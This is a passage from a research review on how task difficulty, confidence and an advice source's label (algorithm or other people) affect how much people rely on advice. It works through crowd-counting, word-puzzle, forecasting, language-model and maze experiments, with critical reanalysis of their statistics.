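The effect is also small enough that the meaning of the failed replication of Gino and Moore depends on its sample size. If blurring raises the weight on advice by as much as Wang and Du measured, an experiment with 94 people would produce a significant result a little under 60% of the time. A failed replication of that size would not be surprising, but one with many hundreds of participants would be hard to reconcile with Wang and Du's estimate.

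Evidence from outside the laboratory is consistent with confidence affecting how much weight people give advice, but does not establish that it does. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025) examined contestants on a game show who received advice from family, celebrities or viewers in their hometown. They gave the advice an average weight of 0.58, and those who had won a larger share of earlier rounds gave it less. Past wins may have made contestants more confident, but they may also have reflected skill, in which case giving advice less weight was sensible. The paper lists task difficulty, the stakes and public scrutiny among the possible reasons for the high average weight.

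### How the finding spread

Before Gino and Moore's result appeared in a journal, *Harvard Business Review* covered it in March 2006, and Law Department Management Blog's *Advice biases that vary by the problem’s difficulty and the cost* used it to suggest that corporate lawyers be slower to dismiss advice on easy questions and more sceptical of it on hard ones. The guidance on hard questions depends on people overweighting advice on hard tasks, and Wang and Du's results do not support that part of Gino and Moore's claim.

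Researchers have also cited the result as established. *Seeking advice* lists it among the evidence for its account of why people favour their own opinions. Schultze and colleagues name three "very robust" findings from judge-advisor research, but an effect of task difficulty is not among them. The three are that people give better advice more weight, that they favour their own opinion over advice, and that independent, well-meant advice improves their accuracy.

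Experimenters who later asked people to count crowds with advice from an algorithm also cited the 2007 paper as showing that people rely more on advice when tasks are harder. Their own measurements do not depend on whether that result was right.

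## Counting crowds with advice from an algorithm or from other people

Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, compared advice from an algorithm with advice from other people on easy and hard versions of the same task. This comparison can test whether difficulty makes people turn to algorithms in particular, which an experiment on human advice alone cannot do. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments with 1,500 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay.

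Participants estimated how many people were in each of ten photographs, which showed between 15 and 5,000. Five photographs were hard. The five easy ones were the bottom left or bottom right quarters of the hard ones, enlarged to the same size, so the two sets differed mainly in the number of people. The easy photographs were easy only by comparison, since a quarter of a picture of 5,000 people would still show 1,250 if they were evenly spread.

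After each first estimate, participants rated from 1 to 4 how confident they were of being within 10% of the truth. They then saw a number that supposedly came from either "an algorithm trained on 5000 images" or the average guess of 5,000 other people, and estimated again. The number was the same under both labels, and participants learned nothing else about either source. Each participant saw only one label in the first and third experiments, but saw each label five times in the second.

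Bogert (2021), in the thesis *Essays on the Human Propensity to Rely on Algorithms*, which reprints the paper with its supplementary tables, gives two reasons for expecting people to favour the algorithm more on hard pictures. The first is that algorithms don't tire, while other people are likely to skimp on a long count. The second is that mistakes are harder to see in a large crowd. If an algorithm reports five people in a picture of three people and two dogs, the error is obvious, but a count of 5,000 is believable for a park with 2,000 people and 2,000 dogs. The first reason compares the accuracy of the two sources, but the second is about losing the ability to check a count, which applies to other people's counts as much as to the algorithm's.

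### How much the difficulty and the label each added

Participants gave advice more weight when the task was harder, whether the advice was labeled as coming from an algorithm or from other people. The weights below are calculated from the regression coefficients in the thesis for a participant of average accuracy, and the increases are calculated before rounding.

| Experiment | Label on the advice | Easy pictures | Hard pictures | Rise |
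|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (530 people) | Crowd | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| First (530 people) | Algorithm | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.17 |
| Second (514 people) | Crowd | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| Second (514 people) | Algorithm | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.16 |

When the same number came from a group of other people, reliance rose with difficulty about three quarters as much as it did for the algorithm. Most of the effect of difficulty therefore applies to advice in general.

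In the simplest model of the first experiment, participants gave advice 0.15 more weight on hard pictures than on easy ones. With all the controls included, the difference was 0.08. In that fuller model, participants gave advice labelled as coming from an algorithm 0.108 more weight than advice from other people on easy pictures, and this gap was 0.036 wider on hard pictures. In the second and third experiments, the gap widened by 0.038 and 0.037 from easy to hard pictures.

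Each of the three estimates is only just statistically significant, with p-values between 0.028 and 0.037. But the estimates come from separate samples and are almost the same, so the effect is probably real, though small. The combined estimate is about 0.037, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.02 to 0.06. For someone who first guessed 1,000 and saw advice of 2,000, an effect of this size would move the final answer 37 people closer to the advice. The paper's summary that people rely "substantially more" on algorithmic advice for difficult questions describes the whole rise in reliance better than the part added by the label.

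In the first experiment, the algorithm label may not have had a special effect on hard pictures. Participants gave the algorithm 26% more weight than the crowd on easy pictures and 27% more on hard ones. If the label raises reliance by about a quarter at either difficulty, the absolute gap will be wider wherever reliance is already higher. The second experiment fits this explanation less well, because the increases were 12% and 16%.

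In the second experiment, algorithm appreciation appeared on both easy and hard pictures and was somewhat larger on hard ones. For a participant of average accuracy, the label adds about 0.05 on easy pictures, as in the table. Bogert and colleagues conclude instead that people prefer the algorithm only on hard pictures, because the label's coefficient for easy ones was a non-significant 0.027. But their model lets the label's effect vary with accuracy, so that coefficient describes only the people with the least accurate first guesses.

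The extra effect on hard items did not appear in the other tasks in Bogert's thesis, which included writing captions for pictures and deciding how much bail a suspect should pay. When Bogert pooled these with the first counting experiment, the label added 0.02 on hard items, which was not distinguishable from zero. Bogert acknowledges that it is difficult to make a bail decision harder in a way that participants notice, so that task is a weak test. Bogert and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which difficulty had no effect on algorithm appreciation or made people rely less on algorithms.

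### Confidence accounts for part of the rise

On the four-point scale, participants were 0.58 points less confident about hard pictures. This difference was far more consistent than the difference in accuracy, as in Wang and Du's experiment with blurred photographs.

The thesis gives enough detail to estimate how much lower confidence contributes to the rise in reliance, although two rows of the table for the first experiment appear to be swapped. As printed, the weight on advice falls by 0.088 with each successive picture, or almost 0.8 over the ten pictures, and barely changes with confidence. In the other two experiments, the weight falls as confidence rises and barely changes with picture order. The figures are consistent if 0.088 is instead the fall in weight for each extra point of confidence. A 0.58-point loss of confidence should then raise the weight by 0.05 (0.58 × 0.088), and the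 effect of difficulty does shrink by 0.05, from 0.13 to 0.08, when the model accounts for confidence and picture order. On this reading, lower confidence would explain about two fifths of the rise, compared with a little over a quarter in Wang and Du's data.

Less confident people also rely more on real algorithms. Pálfi and colleagues asked 157 family doctors in the UK to estimate the cancer risk of hypothetical patients, then showed them an established risk calculator's estimate. The less certain doctors were of their first estimate, the more they shifted it toward the calculator's.

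The doctors' average weight on the calculator's advice was 0.54, but they landed near the middle, between their own estimate and the calculator's, only 12% of the time. They ignored the advice 29% of the time and adopted it exactly 27% of the time. If people counting crowds behave the same way, a rise of 0.13 in the average weight could mean that they copied the advice instead of keeping their own guess on 13 more pictures out of 100. Following the rule "this is hard, so copy the computer" would produce this change, but so would comparing the two answers and picking the more credible one.

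### The distance between the first guess and the advice

First guesses are also further from the advice when the crowd is large, and this distance alone can change the weight people give the advice. The simple forms of social judgement theory and the stimulus-response account predict a lower weight at greater distances, but *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015) found that this prediction fails when the advice is close to the first guess.

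In six experiments, people estimated quantities such as the distance between two European capitals. A computer generated the advice by adding a set amount to each person's first estimate or subtracting it. When the advice was only 5% away from the first estimate, people kept that estimate about 80% of the time. The weight people gave the advice rose steeply until the advice was about 64% away, then levelled off or slowly declined. Nearby advice still influenced people by making them more confident in their first estimate.

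This pattern could make the weight on advice rise from easy to hard pictures even if difficulty had no other effect. A participant who counts 28 people and sees advice of 30 will probably keep 28, which gives a weight of 0. One who guesses 1,000 and sees advice of 2,000 is in the range where people give advice the most weight. The first participant trusts the advice at least as much as the second but has almost nothing to correct.

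The controls in the crowd-counting study do not remove this problem. Bogert and colleagues adjusted for the accuracy of the first guess, which is the same as its closeness to the advice when the advice is the true number. But they measured accuracy as a rank among everyone who saw the same picture. The average rank is 0.5 on every picture, however far off the guesses are, so the adjustment cannot account for first guesses being further from the advice on hard pictures.

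The adjustment does show how much distance might matter within a single picture. In the first experiment, people with the most accurate guesses gave the advice 0.20 less weight than those with the least accurate. That difference is larger than the whole effect of difficulty, although it was below 0.10 in the other two experiments. The data are public, so other researchers could repeat the analysis with the actual distances. Until then, the 0.15 rise is best read as the combined effect of difficulty and distance.

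The distance between participants' first guesses and the advice is a less likely explanation for the effect of the label. In the first experiment, first guesses were about equally accurate whichever label participants saw, so they were also about equally far from the advice.

### When the advice was always right

In the first two experiments, the advice was always the true number, so the best weight to give it was 1 on every picture. People relied on the advice too little throughout. Relying on it more for hard pictures was bound to help them, so the extra reliance is not evidence of good judgement.

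Participants could not know that the advice was perfect. Bogert never gave them the correct answers, to keep them from sharing the answers with later participants. They could check the advice against their own count for the smallest crowds, but for large crowds they could judge it only by its label.

Someone who thought carefully about the labels might still have relied more on the algorithm for large crowds. People tend to underestimate large quantities, according to *Crowd control* (Jayles, Sire and Kurvers, 2021), and averaging 5,000 guesses does not remove an error that most people share. An algorithm trained on photographs need not have this bias, so its advantage over the averaged guesses could well grow with the number to be counted. This reasoning would produce the small extra effect of the label on hard pictures, but so would an unexamined assumption that computers are good with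 big numbers.

Participants' wish to save effort could also explain the results. They earned $1.50, and the most accurate fifth received a bonus of 50 cents, an amount they did not know beforehand. The bonus was therefore worth an average of 10 cents per participant. At the $10 an hour that Bogert aimed to pay, that is 36 seconds' pay, or less than four seconds per picture. For so little money, accepting a plausible number made more sense than carefully counting several hundred heads. The experiments never varied the bonus, so they cannot show whether people would have relied less on the advice if accuracy had paid better.

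The time people spent gives only weak evidence about effort. Bogert expected participants to spend less time on their second estimate after seeing an algorithm's advice, especially on hard pictures, but found no such difference in any experiment. In the first experiment, people who received the algorithm's advice spent slightly less time on their first guesses (p = 0.045). There was no difference on the first picture, before they had seen any advice, so they may have put in less work once they knew help was coming. Bogert also points out that people on Mechanical Turk are paid by the task, so they have a reason to hurry whatever advice they get.

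### The people left out of the analysis

Bogert and colleagues excluded participants who copied the advice every time or ignored it every time, because they were probably not paying attention. This removed 14 people from the first experiment, 67 from the second and 39 from the third. Several of the 67 wrote to the researchers that they had misread "note the source of the advice" as an instruction to enter the advice as their answer.

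In the first two experiments, however, copying the advice every time was the best possible strategy, because the advice was always exactly right. The exclusions therefore removed some of the participants whose behaviour was closest to the benchmark, whatever their reasons for copying.

Including people who always copy or always ignore advice would modestly lower the average rise in reliance, because they cannot rely on advice more for hard pictures. In the second experiment, which had the most such people, the rise would fall from about 0.14 to 0.12.

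### When half the advice was wrong

The third experiment, with 456 participants, is more informative about judgement. They saw the true number for half the pictures and twice the true number for the other half.

Overall, Bogert and colleagues report that participants gave correct advice 0.11 more weight than doubled advice, and that this gap was 0.035 wider for advice from the algorithm than for advice from other people. They interpret the wider gap as a sign that participants penalized the algorithm's mistakes more harshly. They also report an interaction of −0.146 between the quality of the advice and the difficulty of the picture, but say little about it beyond noting that people respond to both.

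Participants gave more weight to correct advice than to bad advice on easy pictures, but the interaction between advice quality and difficulty is large enough to remove this difference on hard ones. The regression codes both correct advice and hard pictures as 1, so 0.114 is the extra weight on correct advice from the crowd on easy pictures. On hard pictures, the extra weight is 0.114 − 0.146, or −0.03. For the algorithm, it is 0.15 on easy pictures (0.114 + 0.035) and about zero on hard ones (0.114 + 0.035 − 0.146). The direction matches a registered hypothesis that bad advice would reduce reliance more on easy pictures than on hard ones, which Bogert and colleagues list as supported.

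The coefficients and the overall average of 0.451 together imply approximately these weights, for a participant of average confidence:

| Label and picture | Correct advice | Doubled advice | Extra weight on correct advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd, easy | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Crowd, hard | 0.42 | 0.45 | −0.03 |
| Algorithm, easy | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| Algorithm, hard | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.00 |

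The paper does not test the gaps on hard pictures separately, but judging by the standard errors, their margin of error is probably about 0.03 either way. The slight preference for doubled advice from the crowd could be due to chance. People are very unlikely to have preferred correct advice as strongly on hard pictures as they did on easy ones.

Confidence followed a similar pattern. Correct advice from the crowd raised people's confidence more than advice that had been doubled, by 6.5 percentage points on easy pictures and 1.6 points on hard ones.

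In this experiment, people relied more on advice when the pictures were hard, but mostly when the advice was wrong. Difficulty raised the weight on doubled advice by 0.17 when it came from other people and 0.20 when it came from the algorithm, but raised the weight on correct advice by only 0.02 and 0.06. This is probably because people could reject a doubled number on an easy picture after a rough count, whereas for a crowd of 2,000, both 2,000 and 4,000 look possible.

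On easy pictures, correct advice was usually closer to people's first guesses than incorrect advice was, and people often leave their answer unchanged when advice is very close. This should have lowered the weight they gave correct advice, so distance does not explain why they gave it more weight than incorrect advice. They may have been better at telling good advice from bad than the gaps of 0.11 and 0.15 suggest.

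### Whether the reliance on hard pictures was too high

People who cannot tell which advice is wrong have to give all of it the same weight, and the best weight depends on how accurate the advice is on average. Here half the numbers were exact and half were 100% too high, a typical (root mean square) error of 71%. For a participant whose own guesses have no tendency to be too high or too low, the best weight is 0.07 if those guesses are typically off by 20%, and 0.33 if they are typically off by 50%. For a participant who always guesses 50% too low, it is 0.40, because advice that is too high on average helps to correct a low guess.

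Relying more on advice for hard pictures was therefore reasonable for anyone whose percentage errors grew with the size of the crowd, even though half the advice was badly wrong. The amount of weight people gave the advice is harder to justify, at least for the algorithm. On hard pictures, they gave an average weight of about 0.44 to advice from other people and 0.58 to advice from the algorithm. A weight of 0.58 would be right only if first guesses were typically off by more than about 80%. Some guesses may have been that far off, but the paper reports accuracy only as a rank.

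People made a clearer mistake on the easy pictures, which they could count. Someone who had counted 30 heads and then saw an algorithm's advice of 60 would, at the average weight of 0.37, change the answer to 41, which is worse than ignoring the advice.

Participants in the third experiment seem to have grown warier of the advice. The weight they gave it fell by 0.008 with each picture, or about 0.07 from the first to the last, with no comparable fall in the first two experiments. People may have noticed some absurd numbers and trusted the source less afterwards, even though nobody told them the right answers. This suggests that they were slowly forming a view of the adviser's accuracy.

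But they could learn from the easy pictures how often the advice was wrong in general. The doubled numbers were off by the same percentage on small crowds as on large ones, so participants had no reason to be more cautious with the hard pictures.

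## Word puzzles and forecasts: results that differ from the crowd-counting study

Someone looking at a photograph of a large crowd cannot easily tell the right total from one twice as big. In other tasks, the right answer is easier to recognise. In the remote associates test, people see three words, such as "cross", "rain" and "tie", and look for a fourth that goes with each of them, in this case "bow". Finding the answer may take minutes, but most people who see it can confirm it in seconds.

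Bogert, Lauharatanahirun and Schecter (2022), in *Human preferences toward algorithmic advice in a word association task*, gave 18 of these puzzles to each of 154 people on Mechanical Turk, using the judge-advisor format. Some participants read that the advice came from an algorithm trained on similar problems, and others read that it was the consensus of other people. The advice was right half the time. The other half of the time, it was based on a word that fitted only two of the puzzle's three words, such as "hair", which goes with "cross" and "tie" but not "rain". The puzzles were rated medium, hard or very hard based on the average time earlier solvers had taken.

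People changed their answers in 31% of cases with the algorithm's advice and 18% with the crowd's. The algorithm's advice had significantly more influence at all three levels of difficulty, but the paper reports no test of whether this difference grew as the puzzles got harder. The experiment was too small to test this well. With 924 answers at each level, an estimate of how much the difference changed between medium and very hard puzzles would have a margin of error of at least 8 percentage points. In the crowd-counting study, the label's extra effect on hard pictures was under 4 points of weight on advice, and a similar effect here could easily go undetected.

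### The groups differed before they saw any advice

The people who received the algorithm's advice also did worse, finishing with 66.5% of their answers right, compared with 79.7% for people who received the crowd's. Bogert and colleagues suggest that people become complacent when they rely on a machine. But most of the difference existed before anyone received advice, as can be calculated from the counts they report.

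| | Algorithm label | Crowd label |
|---|---|---|
| First answer right | 59% | 73% |
| Final answer right | 67% | 80% |
| Changed a wrong first answer | 68% | 60% |
| Changed a right first answer | 6% | 3% |

Advice raised accuracy by about 8 points in the algorithm group and 7 in the crowd group, so the final gap of 13 points is not evidence that the algorithm label made people less accurate. Random assignment should have produced groups of similar ability, and a 14-point gap in first answers is large for chance. People who expected an algorithm's help may have tried less hard on their first answers, but the experiment cannot confirm this.

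The uneven start also inflates the label's apparent effect on reliance. People change wrong answers far more often than right ones, and the algorithm group had more wrong answers to change. If both groups had started with the overall average of 65% right, their rates of change would have been about 27% and 23%. In a model that controlled for whether the first answer was right, the odds of a change were still 1.9 times as high for advice labeled as the algorithm's. But the label probably raised the rate of change by closer to 4 percentage points than to 13.

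Bogert and colleagues also compare only the people who started wrong and then changed their answer. Of these, 40% of the algorithm group ended up right, compared with 55% of the crowd group. This comparison leaves out everyone who kept a wrong answer, which the crowd group did more often. Of all wrong first answers, 27% in the algorithm group and 33% in the crowd group were corrected. That difference is only borderline significant even if each person's 18 answers are treated as independent, and it may exist because the algorithm group was worse at the puzzles.

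### When people can recognise the right answer

If people can recognise a right answer, they can safely use more advice on hard puzzles. They are more likely to start out wrong on these, so good advice should change more of their answers, but they should still reject bad advice when they check it against the three words. Their reliance would rise with difficulty even if they knew nothing about the adviser's accuracy. The adviser's label would also matter less, because they could judge the suggested word itself.

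By the benchmark for checking advice, people should have tested every suggested word they saw. One randomly chosen puzzle in each set of six paid $1 for a right answer, so each right answer was worth about 17 cents on average. Participants earned $5 for roughly half an hour, so five seconds of their time spent checking was worth a cent or two. Harder puzzles take longer to solve, but testing a suggested word takes about as long on a hard puzzle as on an easier one, unless the phrases are unfamiliar.

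Participants seem to have accepted most of the right words they saw. On six of the 18 puzzles, they saw only a probability that their first answer was correct, and on another six they had to pay for the advice. They could therefore have seen the right word on at most a third of the puzzles. They corrected 29% of their wrong first answers, which is close to that limit, although some people may have found the word by thinking again.

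People often switched from one wrong answer to another, even though a quick test would have ruled out the bad suggestions. This didn't reduce their accuracy, and they gave up a right answer in only 6% of possible cases in the algorithm group and 3% in the crowd group.

Buying advice cost 10 cents. Because the advice was right only half the time, it was worth at most about 8 cents, even to someone with no hope of solving the puzzle, so the best choice was never to buy it, however hard the puzzle. But someone who assumed the advice was always right would have had reason to buy it whenever they thought their own chance of being right was below 40%. They would then buy more advice on harder puzzles, which would be reasonable given their false belief.

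People can recognise a right answer to a word puzzle, which could explain why difficulty would have little effect on their preference for algorithms in that task but some effect in crowd counting. The 2022 experiment does not establish this, because it had no version with answers that were hard to check. A direct test would keep the puzzles the same and vary whether participants could see the three words while judging the advice.

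### One photograph that some people found harder

Bogert and colleagues contrast their crowd-counting results with two earlier studies. They cite Logg, Minson and Moore for finding that task difficulty had no effect on reliance, and a forecasting study for finding less reliance on harder tasks. Both citations have some basis, but the evidence behind them is weaker than they suggest.

Logg and colleagues never varied task difficulty. Their result on difficulty comes from the weight-guessing experiment, in which all 202 participants saw the same photograph. Participants' ratings of how hard the judgement had been did not correlate significantly with the weight they gave to advice in either the algorithm group or the human-advice group (p > 0.37 in both).

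The result therefore concerns differences between people in perceived difficulty. It is imprecise because each group had only about 100 people, and the data are compatible with a correlation as high as 0.28. The difference Wang and Du found between blurred and clear photographs of coins is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.22, so Logg and colleagues could have missed an effect of that size.

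More surprisingly, people's confidence in their first guess in the same experiment did not predict how much weight they gave the advice (p = 0.37). In both the coin and crowd-counting experiments, less confident people relied on advice more. The difference may come from comparing different people instead of one person's answers to easy and hard items. Some people say they are 90% sure of almost everything, so a drop in a person's confidence is a better measure of how hard they found a particular photograph than the rating alone.

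### Forecasts that turned out to be hard

The evidence for less reliance on harder tasks comes from a forecasting tournament that lasted about seven months. In *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters*, Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues (2020) asked unpaid volunteers questions such as what the exchange rate between the South Korean won and the dollar would be on a given date. The volunteers assigned probabilities to two to five possible answers. Everyone saw a chart of past values, and a randomly chosen group also saw a forecast from ARIMA, a standard statistical method that projects a series from its own past.

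Forecasters saw the machine's forecast before giving their own, so this was not a judge-advisor experiment, although Bogert and colleagues describe it as one. Abeliuk and colleagues instead used the control group to estimate what the forecasters would have said without the machine's forecast. Forecasters gave that forecast an average weight of only 0.14. The study did not compare the machine's advice with human advice, so it cannot show whether difficulty affects algorithm appreciation.

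Difficulty was the control group's average Brier score, which measures the squared distance between the forecast probabilities and what happened, with 0 for a perfect forecast. When a question was one standard deviation harder, forecasters gave the machine about 0.02 less weight, a fall from about 0.14 to 0.12. The citation is right about the direction, but the effect is small and only borderline significant (p just under 0.05 in one version of the analysis and between 0.05 and 0.1 in another). Abeliuk and colleagues write in their discussion that forecasters use the machine's advice when the task is difficult, which is the opposite of their estimate.

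The Brier score measures how far forecasts were from the outcome, which can differ from how hard a question felt. Suppose a question has two possible answers. A group that gives them equal chances scores 0.5, while a group that gives 90% to the wrong one scores 1.62. By this measure, the question that misled confident forecasters is more than three times as hard as the one that left forecasters unsure. Yet confident forecasters see little reason to consult a machine, even when they are wrong. People who rely on advice when a task *feels* hard could therefore produce the small fall in reliance that Abeliuk and colleagues found.

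Their data offer some support for this explanation. They also measured how much the control group's forecasts varied on each question, a closer measure of how uncertain people were when they answered. People gave the machine slightly more weight on questions where these forecasts varied more, about 0.01 to 0.02 per standard deviation, but this was not significant at the usual threshold either.

Forecasters responded more clearly to how the machine compared with people. Abeliuk and colleagues calculated the share of control-group forecasters that the machine beat on each question. A one-standard-deviation rise in this share went with 0.03 more weight on the machine's forecast. Forecasters also gave the machine more weight when its earlier forecasts had been accurate. Both changes are in the direction of the benchmark. The small effect of difficulty does not indicate poor judgement either,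 because the analysis already accounts for the machine's performance relative to people.

The overall weight of 0.14 was probably too low, because Abeliuk and colleagues describe the machine and the forecasters as performing about equally well, and the best weight for an equally accurate source is 0.5. But their estimates describe groups, not individuals, and they acknowledge they cannot tell whether people distrusted the machine or were just very sure of themselves.

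### Two kinds of expertise

Forecasters who take part in a tournament for months may react differently from people paid a few dollars to count people in a crowd. Abeliuk and colleagues divided their volunteers by accuracy on 126 other questions. The more accurate half gave the machine roughly twice as much weight as the less accurate half did (about 0.15 against 0.07). The more accurate half was also about three times as responsive to whether the machine would outperform people on a given question.

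Logg and colleagues found the opposite with 70 national security professionals, most of them working for the US government. The professionals relied less on advice than 301 members of the public did across four tasks: guessing a stranger's weight and forecasting car sales, a cyber dispute and Brexit. The public favoured the algorithm's advice over human advice, while the professionals heavily discounted both. When the advice came from the algorithm, the public's forecasts were more accurate.

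These two groups were experts in different senses. Abeliuk and colleagues selected people who had forecast well, while Logg and colleagues selected people whose jobs involved national security and who made forecasts at work more often than the public did. A professional who feels sure of an answer may ignore advice on a hard question as readily as on an easy one. But neither team reported whether difficulty affected its experts differently from everyone else, so expertise is only a possible explanation for the conflicting results.

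### Advice from language models

More recent experiments with language models also include a null result, but again the supposedly hard items may not have been hard. In *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers* (Fu and Hanaki, 2024), 87 students at the University of Osaka read 30 news articles and estimated what share of each a person had written. Ten articles were entirely human-written, ten entirely AI-written, and ten mixed. The students then saw an estimate from GPT-4 or from another student and answered again.

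Fu and Hanaki predicted that students would rely more on advice for the mixed articles, because an exact proportion should be harder to judge than all or nothing. They found no such effect. Students gave GPT-4's advice an average weight of 0.59 and other students' advice 0.33, whatever the mix. A follow-up with 133 more students, reported in the paper's February 2026 revision, gave the same result.

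However, the students were not less accurate on the mixed articles, and the follow-up analysis suggests they were slightly more accurate. The scoring helps explain this, because a student who answered 50% every time would be off by 50 points on every article that was all human or all AI, but by only about 19 points on the mixed ones. The experiment shows that reliance did not depend on the type of article, but it is not a good test of task difficulty.

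*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) compared how much people said they intended to rely on a chatbot and on graphical support in industrial tasks. It found no reliable change in the difference between the two as tasks became more complex, but it did not measure what people actually did. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) used a diagram task and found that people's willingness to pay for an AI tool did not depend significantly on whether they had seen it fail on easy or hard items.

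People's beliefs about whether a machine can do a task may matter more than how hard the task is for them, since someone who thinks the machine can't do it has no reason to turn to it when the task gets harder. In Fu and Hanaki's experiment, these beliefs affected both whether students used the advice and how far they moved towards it. The average weight on GPT-4's advice was also lower in 2025 (0.51) than in the 2023 and 2024 sessions, which Fu and Hanaki attribute to changing views of AI's ability to detect AI-written text.

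These beliefs may influence people more before they see the advice than after. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) reports an event-planning experiment in which people asked for AI advice more often if they thought AI was helpful for the task, and less often if they rated their own planning ability highly. Neither belief predicted how much they relied on the advice once they had it. By then they could judge the plan itself, much as people doing word puzzles could judge a suggested word.

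When people know their own accuracy and the algorithm's, they may rely on it more selectively, depending on how hard the item is. In *Adapting to the algorithm*, participants received feedback on their own answers and learned the algorithm's accuracy in advance. Most then saved their help requests for harder items and ignored or overruled the algorithm's recommendations on easier ones.

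## Mazes with a fallible AI: the cost of checking

Mazes are a good test of whether people accept advice on hard tasks to save effort, because a patient person can check an AI's answer to a large maze, unlike its count of a large crowd. The main evidence that they do comes from five online experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, with 731 people in total.

Participants saw a maze with a starting point and four exits, and had to pick the true exit. Easy mazes measured 10×10 squares, medium ones 25×25 and hard ones 50×50. An AI suggested an exit each time. The researchers wrote its answers and made 80% of them right at every size. Some participants saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall, so anyone who traced the path could discover the error.

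Participants first solved two mazes of each size alone, then five of each size with the AI, which made one mistake in each set of five. They learned the right answers during this practice but not during the main task, and the researchers never told them how accurate the AI was.

### How often people accepted a wrong exit

In the first experiment, 170 people did 30 easy and medium mazes, and another 170 did 15 hard ones. Half of each group saw the highlighted path. Those who didn't see it accepted far more of the AI's wrong exits on medium mazes than on easy ones. The odds of accepting a wrong exit were about 53 times as high on medium mazes, with a 95% interval from 13 to 240. The estimated difference in the logarithm of the odds, easy minus medium, was −3.97, with a 95% interval from −5.48 to −2.53.

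An earlier version of the experiment's write-up, by Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *When Do XAI Methods Work?*, gives coefficients that convert into percentages for a typical participant on a typical maze:

| Maze | Wrong exits accepted, exit only | Wrong exits accepted, path highlighted |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (10×10) | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Medium (25×25) | 20% | 9% |
| Hard (50×50) | 67% | 27% |

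Averages over all participants would be less extreme, because people and mazes vary. The hard mazes also had different participants from the other two sizes. Even so, a rise from almost nothing to two thirds is much larger than any effect of difficulty in the experiments on photographs.

Some of the overreliance on medium mazes may be coincidence, because a person who gets lost and picks an exit at random will choose the AI's wrong exit a quarter of the time. Random picks cannot explain a figure of 67%, but the experiment had no group that did the main task without the AI, so it cannot show how often people chose the AI's wrong exit by chance.

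The highlighted path clearly reduced overreliance on hard mazes, where the odds of accepting a wrong exit were 5.7 times as high without it. On medium mazes, the odds were 2.5 times as high without the path, but the interval was wide enough to include no difference. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that the medium mazes were not hard enough for the path to save much effort. However, the two estimates are too imprecise to show that the path helped more on hard mazes than on medium ones.

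On easy mazes, showing the path made no detectable difference to how often people accepted wrong exits. The researchers had predicted this because the path saves little work there. But people almost never accepted wrong exits on these mazes, so no explanation could have reduced the number much.

### Whether accepting the AI's exit made sense

The researchers tested the mazes on six people working alone and kept only the easy mazes that all six solved. Someone who accepts every answer from an AI that is right 80% of the time therefore loses about 20 points of accuracy on easy mazes. People avoided this mistake almost completely.

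On hard mazes, accepting the AI's exit probably didn't reduce accuracy compared with working alone. In pilot studies, people solved 83.5% of mazes across all three sizes. If they solved nearly all the easy ones, and each size counted equally, they solved about 75% of the medium and hard ones, and probably a smaller share of the hard ones alone. The researchers had also dropped any medium or hard maze that all six testers solved. The AI was right 80% of the time, so it was probably somewhat more accurate than an unaided participant on hard mazes. A person who accepted all its answers would have 100% overreliance but would probably solve more hard mazes than most people who ignored it.

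A careful person could do better than either, since a maze has a definite solution. The question is whether the extra accuracy is worth the work. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, give a rule for choosing between accepting an AI's answer and solving the problem alone. In the notation of the earlier checking formula, a person should accept when

$$p_a \ge p_h - \frac{c}{L}$$

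where $p_a$ and $p_h$ are the chances that the AI and the person are right, $c$ is the cost of solving the problem and $L$ is the difference in value between a right and a wrong answer. On an easy maze, with $p_h$ near 1 and $p_a$ at 0.8, accepting makes sense only if the effort costs more than a fifth of what a right answer is worth. On a hard maze, with $p_h$ near 0.75, accepting makes sense even if the effort costs nothing, unless the person can raise their accuracy by working harder.

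In the first three experiments, participants earned a flat $4 for about 20 minutes, so they had no financial reason to check an exit in a maze of any size. They solved the easy mazes anyway, so being right must have mattered to them. Some said they enjoyed the mazes, and some may have wanted to do the job properly. These small rewards could justify a few seconds' work on a 10×10 maze but not a long search of a 50×50 one. Accepting wrong exits on hard mazes was therefore sensible for the participants, although it would be bad for anyone who needed the right answer.

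### Making errors harder or easier to see

If people accept wrong exits to avoid the work of checking, an explanation should help only when it makes checking easier. In their second experiment, Vasconcelos and colleagues gave another 170 people the AI's path as a list of moves, such as "left, up, right, up". The list contained the same information as the highlighted path, but participants had to trace it onto the maze step by step.

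The odds of accepting a wrong exit were about five times as high with the written path as with the highlighted one on medium and hard mazes. The written path was no better or worse than no explanation at any size, which counts against the idea that the mere presence of an explanation makes people trust an AI. The difference between the written and highlighted paths on medium mazes also suggests that the highlighted path helps at that size, although the comparison in the first experiment was inconclusive.

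A third experiment used only hard mazes and made the errors more obvious. For 16 people, the highlighted path stopped where it hit a wall. For another 15, it continued past the wall in blue. The people who saw the blue marking accepted none of the AI's wrong exits.

The 15 people saw three wrong exits each, so the count is 0 out of 45, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. The model's estimates for this group are very large and very uncertain (41.7 in log-odds compared with no explanation, with an interval from 5 to 154) because a rate of zero has no finite value on the log-odds scale. The path that stopped at the wall also led to less overreliance than no explanation, but its effect was not distinguishable from that of the ordinary highlighted path.

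A person who rejects a wrong exit still has to find the right one. But someone who accepts every unmarked path, and guesses among the other three exits whenever blue appears, would get about 87% of the mazes right without solving any. That is better than the AI's 80% and takes almost no work. Marking errors this way is rarely possible outside an experiment, because a program that could tell where its path crossed a wall could also look for another path.

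The second and third experiments took their comparison groups from the first, so the three results are not independent. The fourth experiment used new participants and again found less overreliance with the highlighted path. The odds of accepting a wrong exit were about 12 times as high without the highlighted path.

### Paying for right answers

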